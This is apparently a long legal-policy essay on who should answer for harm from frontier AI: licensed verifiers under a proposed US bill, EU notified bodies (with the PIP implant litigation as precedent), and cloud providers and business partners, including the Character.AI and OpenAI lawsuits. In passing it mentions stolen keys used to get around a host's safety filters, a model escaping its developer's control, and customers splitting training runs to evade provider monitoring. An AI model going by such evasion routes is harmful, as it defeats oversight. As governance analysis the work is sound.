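The requirement to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. If no firm applied for a licence, the largest developers could go on releasing models without any adequacy assessment. The drafters have decided in advance, in the developers' favour, what happens when no firm will take on the required role, a question that caught the SEC by surprise in the Ford case.

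The main sanction on an IVO is the loss of its licence. The government must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out not to have kept risk at an acceptable level, however careful the IVO was. The exception is an IVO that had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This exception encourages IVOs to put their objections in writing, which Andersen and EY had little reason to do. It also encourages them to list every weakness they can imagine, and the rating agencies may have become overcautious in a similar way after 2010.

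The bill forbids IVOs from lying in their reports, but its fines for breaching section 5 apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO could lose its licence, and its staff could face prosecution under the general federal law against lying to the government.

### The immunity in section 5(q)

Section 5(q) bars all federal and state claims against a licensed IVO for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. This removes the negligence claim that section 324A might otherwise allow. The IVO only needs to have held a licence at the time of the assessment, so it would still be protected if it later lost the licence.

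The only exception is death or serious physical injury that an IVO causes by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. The defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly probable to outweigh benefit. The PREP Act specifies that this is harder to prove than recklessness. An IVO that signed its report without opening the files would be reckless, but its victims could not win damages unless they showed that it meant to do something wrong.

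Victims would have to prove all this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases (more likely than not). They would have to sue in federal court and could not demand documents until the judge had ruled on a motion to dismiss. Investors suing auditors faced the same delay in getting documents after 1995. An IVO that had followed the bill and all the government's regulations and recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

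The exception does not cover property damage. If a model escaped its developer's control and wrecked $5 billion of equipment without hurting anyone, the owners could not recover anything from the IVO, even if the IVO had taken a bribe. The immunity does not seem to cover harm too small to count as catastrophic, so an IVO might owe damages for a negligent assessment when a model injures 20 people but owe nothing when it injures 200.

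The immunity doesn't cover ordinary compliance auditors. It protects "an IVO", which the bill defines as a licensed body, and applies only to a model that the IVO has assessed under section 5. An unlicensed firm that carries out a compliance audit under section 4 could still be sued for negligence. But a licensed firm that did both the audit and the assessment for the same developer could argue that the immunity covers both, because it extends to all claims over a model the firm has assessed. That would give licensed firms an advantage in competing for compliance audits. It is unclear whether the immunity covers subcontractors, who "stand in the place" of the IVO for its obligations but aren't mentioned in the immunity provision.

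These details have received little publicity. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office covers licensing, referrals and fines under section 5 but omits the immunity. It does explain that the bill is meant to override state laws on frontier safety, including Illinois's. The bill preserves laws that apply to everyone, so negligence claims against compliance auditors would survive. California's rules for auditors might too, because the bill overrides only state laws that impose obligations on developers.

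### Whether IVOs need the protection

The best argument for the immunity is that nobody would do the work without it. Suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year from assessing one developer, and a disaster it missed would bring claims of $1 billion. A 1 per cent chance each year of losing such a case would mean an expected loss of $10 million, which is the whole fee. Methods for testing frontier models are unsettled, jurors judge auditors in hindsight, and some insurers won't cover AI at all. The rating agencies' refusal to sign in 2010 suggests that assessors might indeed turn down the work. Supporters of verification seem content with the bargain. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes IVOs, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification.

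Without immunity, a judgment-proof start-up might still take the work, so the firms most willing to assess frontier models would be those with the least to lose. The immunity would mainly attract large accounting and engineering firms. Liability can deter these firms because they have billions of dollars to lose, but the immunity would protect that money.

Deterrence would then have to come from the threat of losing the licence. A specialist firm that lost its licence would lose most of its business, which is about as much as a court could take from it, but a large accounting firm would only have to close one small department. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms had one, just as regulators have avoided destroying any of the four big audit firms.

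The case against the immunity is somewhat weaker because the developers are wealthy and victims could still sue them. But the immunity would matter most for losses too large for the developer to pay, and those losses are the best reason to require a gatekeeper. The FRONTIER Act copies the PREP Act's protection but leaves out its fund, which compensates people who are seriously injured.

Even if IVOs need some protection, they don't need this much. Protecting honest mistakes would probably be enough to create a market, and it is hard to see why a firm would insist on protection for recklessness too. To get its licence, each IVO must file a plan listing the tests and methods it will use. Congress could make an IVO immune if it followed that plan, and allow negligence claims up to a fixed limit if it skipped a step. Courts would need good records to tell whether an IVO had followed its plan.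 The bill makes IVOs keep the material behind each report for five years, but Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticises it for not requiring contemporaneous records, meaning those that a company makes as events happen. This matters because an IVO's working papers can be no more reliable than the records the developer kept before the IVO arrived.

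## Certification bodies under European law

Europe has had licensed private assessors, called notified bodies, for decades. The FRONTIER Act would shield the assessors it licenses from lawsuits, but notified bodies have no such shield, and thousands of women have sued one of them. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that an EU member state has accredited to check products against EU safety law. The name comes from the state notifying the European Commission of its choice. Under the EU's AI Act, some AI systems will need a notified body's certificate before anyone can sell them, but most will not.

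### Who needs a certificate, and from when

The Act's certification rules cover two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. The first is products, such as medical devices, that already need outside assessment and either use AI for safety or are themselves AI. The second is AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometrics (recognising or classifying people by their faces, voices or other bodily features).

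Conformity assessment is the pre-sale check that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters like data quality, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of the main provision, sets out who must do it.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, official standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
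| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities | As above, but a public authority replaces the notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under existing law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

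A provider that assesses itself checks its quality controls, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it built the system as the documents describe. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* gives the full procedure in four short paragraphs. No outsider has to review anything before the sale, though regulators can investigate later.

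Whether a biometric system needs a notified body depends on harmonised standards, the detailed technical rules that European standards organisations write to show companies how to comply. As these organisations finish their work, fewer biometric systems will need one. Langenbucher notes that EU lawmakers originally wanted notified bodies to assess more high-risk systems, but did not want to rush member states into building them up. The Commission can still extend the requirement to the other listed uses if there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

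Late standards were one reason for postponing the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting dates from August 2026 and August 2027 to those in the table. A system already on the market by its starting date is exempt unless the provider later makes significant changes to its design. A company that starts selling a face recognition system to shops in November 2027 may therefore never need a certificate for it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

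The rules for notified bodies themselves have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Article 31*, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design or market high-risk AI, or do consulting work that could compromise their judgement. It must also take out "appropriate" liability insurance, unless its member state accepts the liability or does the assessments itself.

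These rules are stricter than those in Illinois, but the provider still chooses the notified body and pays it. Shopping around is harder than it was for bond issuers, because a provider can't apply to two bodies at once for the same system, and each body has to tell the others which certificates it has refused. A provider can still apply first to the body with the most lenient reputation.

The 2026 amendments break this link in one small area. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment required for a system that runs on a general-purpose model developed by the same company, or that forms part of a very large online platform. It must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider pays the fee, but the Commission can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly. This resembles the Gujarat reform, although it will cover little besides biometrics.

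### What TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants, and its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, recounts the certification history. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also had to submit a design file. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV approved the file 19 days later. TÜV had therefore certified PIP's procedures and design, but had not tested whether the implants leaving the factory matched them.

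The file specified a medical gel made by the American company Nusil. From October 2002 PIP secretly filled many of its implants with an unauthorised silicone. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. Up to 400,000 women had received PIP implants, including about 60,000 in Colombia and 47,000 in Britain, according to the newspaper report *Thousands of breast implant victims will get payouts after court ruling*.

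PIP's purchase records could have exposed the fraud. In 2004 the company bought no Nusil gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants meant to contain it, as many as it had made in the previous three years combined. PIP deleted the records of its unauthorised gel purchases from its database but left the Nusil entries accurate. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and later told investigators that raw material supplies were among the first things an audit covered.

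PIP's employees hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming, and the French courts concluded that an unannounced audit would inevitably have found it. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have shown that the implants contained something else.

TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it looks, because an auditor would have had to pick one gel out of a long list of materials, separate the relevant implants from PIP's other products, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV said this made sense only for an auditor with grounds for suspicion, and that until 2007 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other companies' did. Old stock could explain one quarter without a purchase, but it is a much weaker explanation for a whole year without one, when production had risen sharply.

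### The same conduct in two countries

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. Because PIP was insolvent, she sued TÜV for €40,000, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017). The Bundesgerichtshof asked the EU court what medical device law had required of TÜV.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the court ruled that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients (Palmer and Campbell, 2017). A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to do whatever was necessary to find out. The court left each country's law to decide whether patients could claim damages from a body that failed in this duty.

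Like knowledge-based liability, this rule can reward an auditor for not looking, so its effect depends heavily on whether a court counts only the warnings the auditor noticed or also those it should have noticed.

Before the EU ruling, every German court that had decided a PIP case had found TÜV not liable, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. In June 2017 the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's claim because nothing in the case suggested that TÜV had had grounds for suspicion. In February 2020 it ruled on a health insurer's claim for the cost of removing implants. It held that a notified body's duties exist partly to protect patients, so a breach can make the body liable to them, and sent the case back to a lower court.

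In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and it had to pay €5.8 million in advance compensation, or €3,400 to each of about 1,700 women. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, so the women had to return the money, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), which found TÜV negligent but limited its liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

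In a second, much larger group of cases, the Toulon court ordered TÜV in 2017 to pay €3,000 in advance to each of about 20,000 women. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) records that the appeal court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected claims from another 6,205 because their papers did not prove that they had the model TÜV had certified.

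In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had been at fault. It agreed that the mismatch between gel and implants was itself evidence that should have prompted an unannounced visit. But it overturned the ruling on damages, because the appeal court had held TÜV liable for implants from April 2001 onwards. PIP did not start using the unauthorised gel until late 2002, and TÜV could not have noticed the mismatch before its audit in November 2004. A court in Lyon has to decide the damages again.

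Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two rulings, from January and June 2024, in which courts also accepted that the certifier can be liable for not making such visits. More than 16 years after the fraud came to light, French courts have settled that TÜV was careless, but not exactly which women it must compensate.

The French claimants had an important advantage because a criminal investigation had already reconstructed PIP's purchases. Most people harmed by an AI system will have no such investigation to rely on. The French cases also show that a certifier pays only for harm that occurs after the check at which it should have found the fault, so the earliest victims may get nothing from it.

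### What the EU changed afterwards

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, closes the gaps that PIP exploited. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples. For devices in the highest risk class, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of essential materials match the number of finished devices. Manufacturers must have enough insurance or other financial cover for claims against them. The regulation did not give patients a new right to sue notified bodies.

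The TÜV companies' trade association, TÜV-Verband, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that a planned EU reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. It has an interest in keeping them because its members earn money from audits, but one member also learned from the PIP litigation what happens without unannounced audits.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, notified bodies must carry out periodic audits under the AI Act, but these need not be unannounced. The bodies read the technical documents, can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, and must run their own tests if the provider's are inadequate. They can examine the model, including its parameters, only if every other reasonable method has failed and they give reasons for the request. The medical rules, which do require surprise visits, still apply alongside the AI Act, so the company behind the medical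 app could expect a surprise visit from its notified body, but the maker of a face recognition system could not.

The AI equivalent of PIP's fraud would be to get a certificate for one model and then sell another. This would be easier than switching gels, because a company can replace a model overnight and the product will look the same. The Act requires providers to report any change that could affect compliance, which works only if they are honest. The notified body could guard against this better by recording a digital fingerprint of the certified model (a short code calculated from its files) and comparing it with the model in use in unannounced checks. This is the closest equivalent to counting the gel, and it would cost very little.

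### What an injured person could claim today

Suppose a notified body has certified the medical app under medical device law, and a patient takes the dangerous dose. The patient would normally sue the app company, since product liability law does not require proof of fault. If the company were insolvent, as PIP was, the patient would sue the notified body instead.

In France, the patient would have to prove that the notified body was careless, much like claimants in the American seal-of-approval cases, and that a proper check would have prevented the injury. A German court could now hear a similar claim. In other member states, the notified body's liability depends on national law, which may never have dealt with the question.

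The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to damages from notified bodies. A job applicant rejected by biased software can't sue one, because providers assess hiring software themselves. Someone whom a shop's face recognition system wrongly identifies as a thief might be able to sue one after December 2027, but their lawyer would have to argue, by analogy with *Schmitt*, that the Act's certification rules exist to protect people like the client. No court has yet decided whether they do. If the police were using the system, a public authority would have certified it, so the claim would fall under the rules on suing the state.

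The European Commission tried to make such claims easier to prove. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

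The directive would have let national law decide whether a notified body owes victims anything, and its disclosure rule did not cover notified bodies. But it would have helped indirectly. The evidence against TÜV came from PIP's own records, and a claimant who could get an AI provider's records might find out what the certifier had overlooked. The EU can also legislate on gatekeepers' liability directly. Since 2013, as Langenbucher mentions, its rules have made credit rating agencies liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct, but it has no equivalent rule for notified bodies.

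### Whom the insurance protects

Article 31(9) of the AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, but this insurance pays only what the body legally owes. If national law doesn't let victims sue a notified body, the insurance will compensate only the body's clients, such as a provider that lost sales because the body wrongly refused it a certificate. The medical device law in *Schmitt* contained almost the same insurance requirement, and the EU court still left liability to national law.

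Even where victims can sue, the requirement for "appropriate" insurance sets no minimum level of cover. If all 400,000 women with PIP implants had received the €3,400 that the first claimants got in advance, the bill would have been €1.36 billion, and few insurers would offer a testing company that much cover. A policy can also exclude people by location. PIP's own insurance covered only harm in France, and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a patient treated in Germany could not use the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination to challenge the restriction.

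EU law on car insurance is much more precise than Article 31(9) of the AI Act. It sets minimum amounts of cover, extends cover to accidents anywhere in the EU, and lets an injured person claim directly from the driver's insurer. Article 31(9) could protect people harmed by certified AI in the same way, but only if the Act also made notified bodies liable to them for careless work.

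## Cloud providers, model hosts and business partners

Unlike a notified body, which has to study a product before certifying it, a cloud provider doesn't approve products and usually knows little about what its customers build. But it can refuse to supply a developer or cut one off overnight, and most developers would then struggle to carry on.

Model hosts and business partners have some of the same power as cloud providers. A model host runs AI models on its own machines and sells access to their answers. A business partner may invest in a developer, license its technology or have a say in its releases. One company can do all of this at once.

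### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews and published privacy policies to work out what cloud providers know about their customers. Most of this information comes from billing and maintenance.

| Information | Does the provider already have it? | Can a customer disguise it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, location of log-ins | Yes | Often | Who the customer claims to be |
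| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all | The largest job the customer could have run |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at some cost in speed | Whether the job looks like training a model or running one |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | Partly, at some cost in speed | The same, in more detail |
| Code, data and settings | No, by design | It has no need to | What the model is learning |

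Billing records alone are enough to calculate the most computing a customer could have used to train a model on rented chips. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the customer can't have done more than about 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Illinois act starts to apply. The true figure would be lower because chips rarely run at full speed, but a regulator would have a number that didn't come from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that Britain, the EU and the United States have all relied on developers to report their own computing use.

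It is harder to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues cited software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but warned that the researchers who tested it had mostly run the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than in a real data centre. More recently, Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, separated training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy using only a single chip's power draw.

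Even 97 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. If a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year and 20 of them are training runs that a regulator cares about, the test would catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 300 others. Heim and colleagues suggest looking only at customers who rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, asking them to declare their work, and investigating when the declaration doesn't match the readings. This would leave far fewer jobs to check.

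A provider cannot tell from any of these readings whether a model is safe. The provider that hosts the medical app sees a steady stream of small requests and a monthly bill, and neither changes when the app starts recommending a dangerous dose.

A model host is better placed to prevent misuse than a company that only rents out machines, because it chooses which models to offer and can put safety filters between the model and the customer. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models this way. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, it sued a group of people who it alleged had used stolen access keys to get around its safety measures and generate thousands of harmful images.

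The host matters most when no one else is monitoring how a model is used. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* considers a business that builds an agent (an AI system that acts on its own) on a freely available model in the cloud, and the agent harms another company. The model's developer may not know that the agent exists. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Her test separates model hosts from cloud providers fairly well, because a host that offers a model without filters has made a choice about that model, while a provider that only rents out the machine on which a customer installs one has not.

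### Why a distant control is blunter

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the further a control is from the use of an AI system, the less it can distinguish good uses from bad. They say some harms, such as the production of child sexual abuse material, can be recognized without context, but most can't. A detailed answer about viruses might help someone design a weapon or a vaccine, and a false news story may be a joke that its readers understand. Someone close to the user can sometimes tell the difference, but a supplier of computing power can't.

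The available remedies are also blunt. A cloud provider that cuts off the app company takes down everything the company keeps on the same account, not just the faulty part. Cutting off the developer of the underlying model might disable hundreds of unrelated products. A careful provider will therefore hesitate to act, even when it has good reason to worry.

Distance also has advantages. A court may never find an anonymous or foreign developer, but the provider can cut off that developer's account at once. Heim and colleagues mention an AI system that spreads from machine to machine like a computer worm. People would want it switched off whatever its purpose, and the companies that own the machines might be the only ones able to do it.

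### What American law asks of a helper

A cloud provider that keeps serving a dangerous customer usually isn't helping that customer in the legal sense, though it is in the everyday sense. Between 2023 and 2026 the Supreme Court ruled without dissent for the company in three cases about companies whose customers had done wrong.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a mass shooting at an Istanbul nightclub, for which Islamic State claimed responsibility. Relatives of a victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that imposes liability for knowingly giving substantial assistance to international terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to stop it. The US Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because a helper must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong to help it succeed,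 and the companies had treated the group like any other user. The more remote the help is from the attack, the stronger the evidence of deliberate participation must be. The Court said a supplier might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold something especially dangerous.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government alleged that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. Federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over the criminal use of their products, but not if a maker knowingly breaks a gun law, which can include aiding a dealer's illegal sale. The Supreme Court ruled that Mexico had not plausibly alleged such aid. It reasoned that a maker that knows some dealers are criminals and doesn't care is still not trying to make their crimes succeed. Mexico also hadn't identified particular illegal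 sales that the makers had helped with.

In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the internet provider Cox had far more specific warnings. Record companies had repeatedly sent it notices identifying subscribers who were illegally sharing music. Cox kept many repeat offenders connected, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a supplier is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that a particular customer will infringe is not enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent, but they would have left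 room for other claims, such as aiding and abetting. Cotropia and Gibson, in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, argue that the majority distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent", though they think the resulting standard is fairly workable.

Suppose a hospital warns the medical app's cloud provider that the app has recommended a dangerous dose, and the provider does nothing. Under the reasoning of these cases, the provider probably isn't an accomplice, because it gives the app company the same service as everyone else and doesn't profit specifically from the bad advice. It would be more likely to be found an accomplice if it had advertised its machines to developers whose models had failed safety tests elsewhere.

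Knowledge-based liability suits cloud providers only if it makes them act on a clear warning. Federal law does little to require this, so a provider can read a warning and do nothing about it.

The three rulings do not settle every case, because *Cox* applies only to copyright and the other two interpret federal statutes. Someone injured by an AI system would usually sue under state law, and state courts can set their own rules for accomplices. They can also allow negligence claims, which don't require intent, but the victim must show that the supplier owed them a duty of care. Courts are reluctant to impose that duty on a company merely because its customer was dangerous.

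### Google and Character.AI

The first big test of these ideas in an AI case involved Google, which was much more than a supplier to Character Technologies. That company makes Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, used the app for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

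*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's allegations about Google. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot called LaMDA as Google engineers. In 2021 they asked to release it, and Google refused on safety and fairness grounds, after employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The two engineers left and founded Character.AI. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with computing power and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's technology and rehired both founders.

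Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to aiding and abetting. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including two claims that matter for other suppliers. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that Google had done anything wrong.

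The first claim treated Google as the maker of a component. A company that supplies a part can be liable for a defective product if it played a substantial role in integrating the part and that integration caused the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design, helped to integrate its models and provided the machines. The judge found these allegations sufficient (Winston & Strawn, 2025). A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed any part of the app (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

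On the second claim, aiding and abetting, the judge held that the 2021 refusal could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. She distinguished *Taamneh* because Google's cloud services were available only to sophisticated customers and Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs, whereas anyone could open a Twitter account.

That distinction may not hold up. Cloud contracts with large AI developers are rarely standard, so by this reasoning most of their providers would lose the protection of *Taamneh*. The Supreme Court also decided *Smith & Wesson* two weeks after her ruling. A judge who followed that case might well reject the claim, because a provider can know that a chatbot is unsafe without wanting it to hurt someone. But Florida law governs the claim, and a Florida court could require less than an intent to harm.

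The component claim seems sturdier, because it depends on what Google did to the product and doesn't require bad intent. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman warns that the reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other companies build on its model. He expects that developers would then offer only their own products, making the market even more concentrated. This reads the ruling broadly, since Garcia alleged that Google took part in the integration, and a developer that sells access to its model on standard terms may not have. Goldman also points out that the judge couldn't consider any steps Google or Character Technologies took to fix the problem after 2021.

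Google's cautious refusal to release the chatbot became the main evidence that it knew of the danger. The ruling may therefore discourage other companies from objecting, or at least from objecting in writing. Lawmakers could protect a partner that refuses and then stays away, while still letting a jury consider the refusal if the partner goes back into business with the same people.

The case settled before a jury heard it. A court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed the settlement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the filings did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties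 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The May 2025 ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view of a complaint, which other courts may follow or ignore.

### Microsoft and the Adams estate

*First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit filed in San Francisco in December 2025, comes closer to pure gatekeeper liability because it accuses a partner of approving a release. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at the home they shared in Connecticut, and then killed himself. First County Bank sued as the executor of her estate, and the defendants include OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and unnamed employees and investors of OpenAI (Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025)).

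The estate alleges that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions and portrayed his mother as a threat to him. It claims that Altman overrode safety objections and rushed the product out. It alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous version "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated" (Fortune, 2025). The estate also alleges that Microsoft profited from the model, GPT-4o, and helped bring it to market. In its safety document for GPT-4o, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for their partnership on safe deployment, according to Insurance Journal. The estate wants damages and an order requiring OpenAI to add safeguards.

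These are allegations, and the thanks in OpenAI's document don't show that Microsoft could have stopped the release or knew that anyone had cut the testing short. If the estate can prove both, its claim will avoid the main weakness of the claims against Twitter and Cox, which supplied a service to the public and failed to withdraw it. Microsoft would have let a particular model be released, knowing that its testing had been cut short. The estate would still have to show that Microsoft owed a duty to Adams, who never used ChatGPT, and that a refusal would have prevented her death.

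The same theory could discourage partners from reviewing releases at all. If Microsoft is liable because it looked at the model and approved it, an investor that never asks about safety is better off. A legislature could remove that advantage by requiring any partner with a contractual veto over a release to review the evidence with reasonable care, whether or not it uses the veto. A partner without a veto would have no duty on this ground. Some partners would give up their vetoes to escape the duty, which would matter little if they had never meant to use them.

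### Rules on customers' identity

Banks must check who their customers are, and two American presidents have tried to make cloud providers do something similar for foreign customers. Donald Trump signed an order to that effect in January 2021. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report when a foreign customer trained a highly capable model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

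Trump revoked the 2023 order when he returned to office in January 2025. This removed the basis for the reporting duty but left the 2021 order in place. In March 2026, Curl and Rozenshtein described the identity rules as "in flux". American providers collect names and payment details for their own purposes, but they have no settled duty under these orders to verify this information.

Applying the rules to the customers that matter most would take little work, because few companies can afford to rent enough chips to train a frontier model. A provider could investigate each of them as thoroughly as a bank investigates a risky client, including identifying the people who ultimately own the company. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the checks to domestic customers that rent this many chips.

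A customer can still split a job among several providers, much as money launderers break up a large deposit. Ansari describes a proposal to count each customer's chip-hours, without reading any code, and issue a warning when they reach a fixed fraction of the legal threshold. If every provider had to report a customer that reached a fifth of 10²⁶ operations, the customer with 20,000 chips would need at least six providers to avoid being reported. But this works only if all the providers take part and somebody adds up their reports. A customer could also use a provider in another country or buy its own machines.

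Identity checks help catch people evading export controls or hiding a training run. They would not protect patients who use the medical app, because its maker is a known company that paid under its own name.

### Surveillance, over-removal and market power

Customers object that a provider responsible for what they do will start to watch them. Detailed records of computing use could reveal how a developer trains its models, which is often its most valuable secret. Curl and Rozenshtein add that officials with the power to cut companies off could use it against firms they dislike. The usual reply is that providers already hold the records a regulator would need most, which show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and that a rule limited to those records would add little surveillance.

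That reply doesn't cover questions about a model's behaviour or its training data. The proposed solution for these is confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip runs a check and reveals only the result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a customer could use it to prove specific facts about a job without exposing the code or data. For instance, a developer might prove that it ran a required safety test on the model it then released. This could eventually make providers much more useful as gatekeepers, but a legislature can't yet assume that every provider offers it. Legal safeguards are also needed against political abuse, such as requiring officials to give written reasons and letting the customer appeal quickly to a court.

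Over-removal is the more serious objection to damages. Suppose a provider makes $100,000 a year from the medical app company and, after a complaint, estimates a 1 per cent chance of owing $50 million. Its expected loss is $500,000, so it will drop the customer, even though it would probably owe nothing. The patients who rely on the app have no say. *Cox* raised the same problem, since ending a subscription because of one music pirate also cuts off everyone else who shares the connection.

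One way to reduce this is to ask for less than a complete cut-off. A provider could pass the warning to the customer and a regulator, limit the chips available to the customer, or stop the one job that caused concern. Heim and colleagues list several such steps. A law could make a provider liable only if it received a specific warning from a regulator or a court and took none of these steps. It could also protect a provider that acted in good faith from customer lawsuits, as banks are protected when they report a suspicious transaction.

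American copyright law shows how such protection can fail. Since 1998, a safe harbour has protected internet companies from damages if they meet certain conditions, including having a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Cox didn't qualify because its policy was inadequate, but after the 2026 ruling it hardly needs the protection. Justice Sotomayor warned that internet providers now have little reason to meet the conditions, since they face almost no liability even if they don't. A safe harbour for cloud providers that act on safety warnings would likewise give them little reason to act unless the law first made them liable for ignoring a warning.

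The last objection is that a few companies would decide who may build AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the computers that most developers use, and all three have stakes in AI developers or models of their own. Google, for example, has supplied computing power to Anthropic while competing with it. A vague duty to refuse unsafe customers would give Google a respectable reason to refuse a rival. Heavy compliance costs could also drive out smaller cloud companies, leaving developers with fewer providers. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because their measures would cover only providers able to support very large AI jobs.

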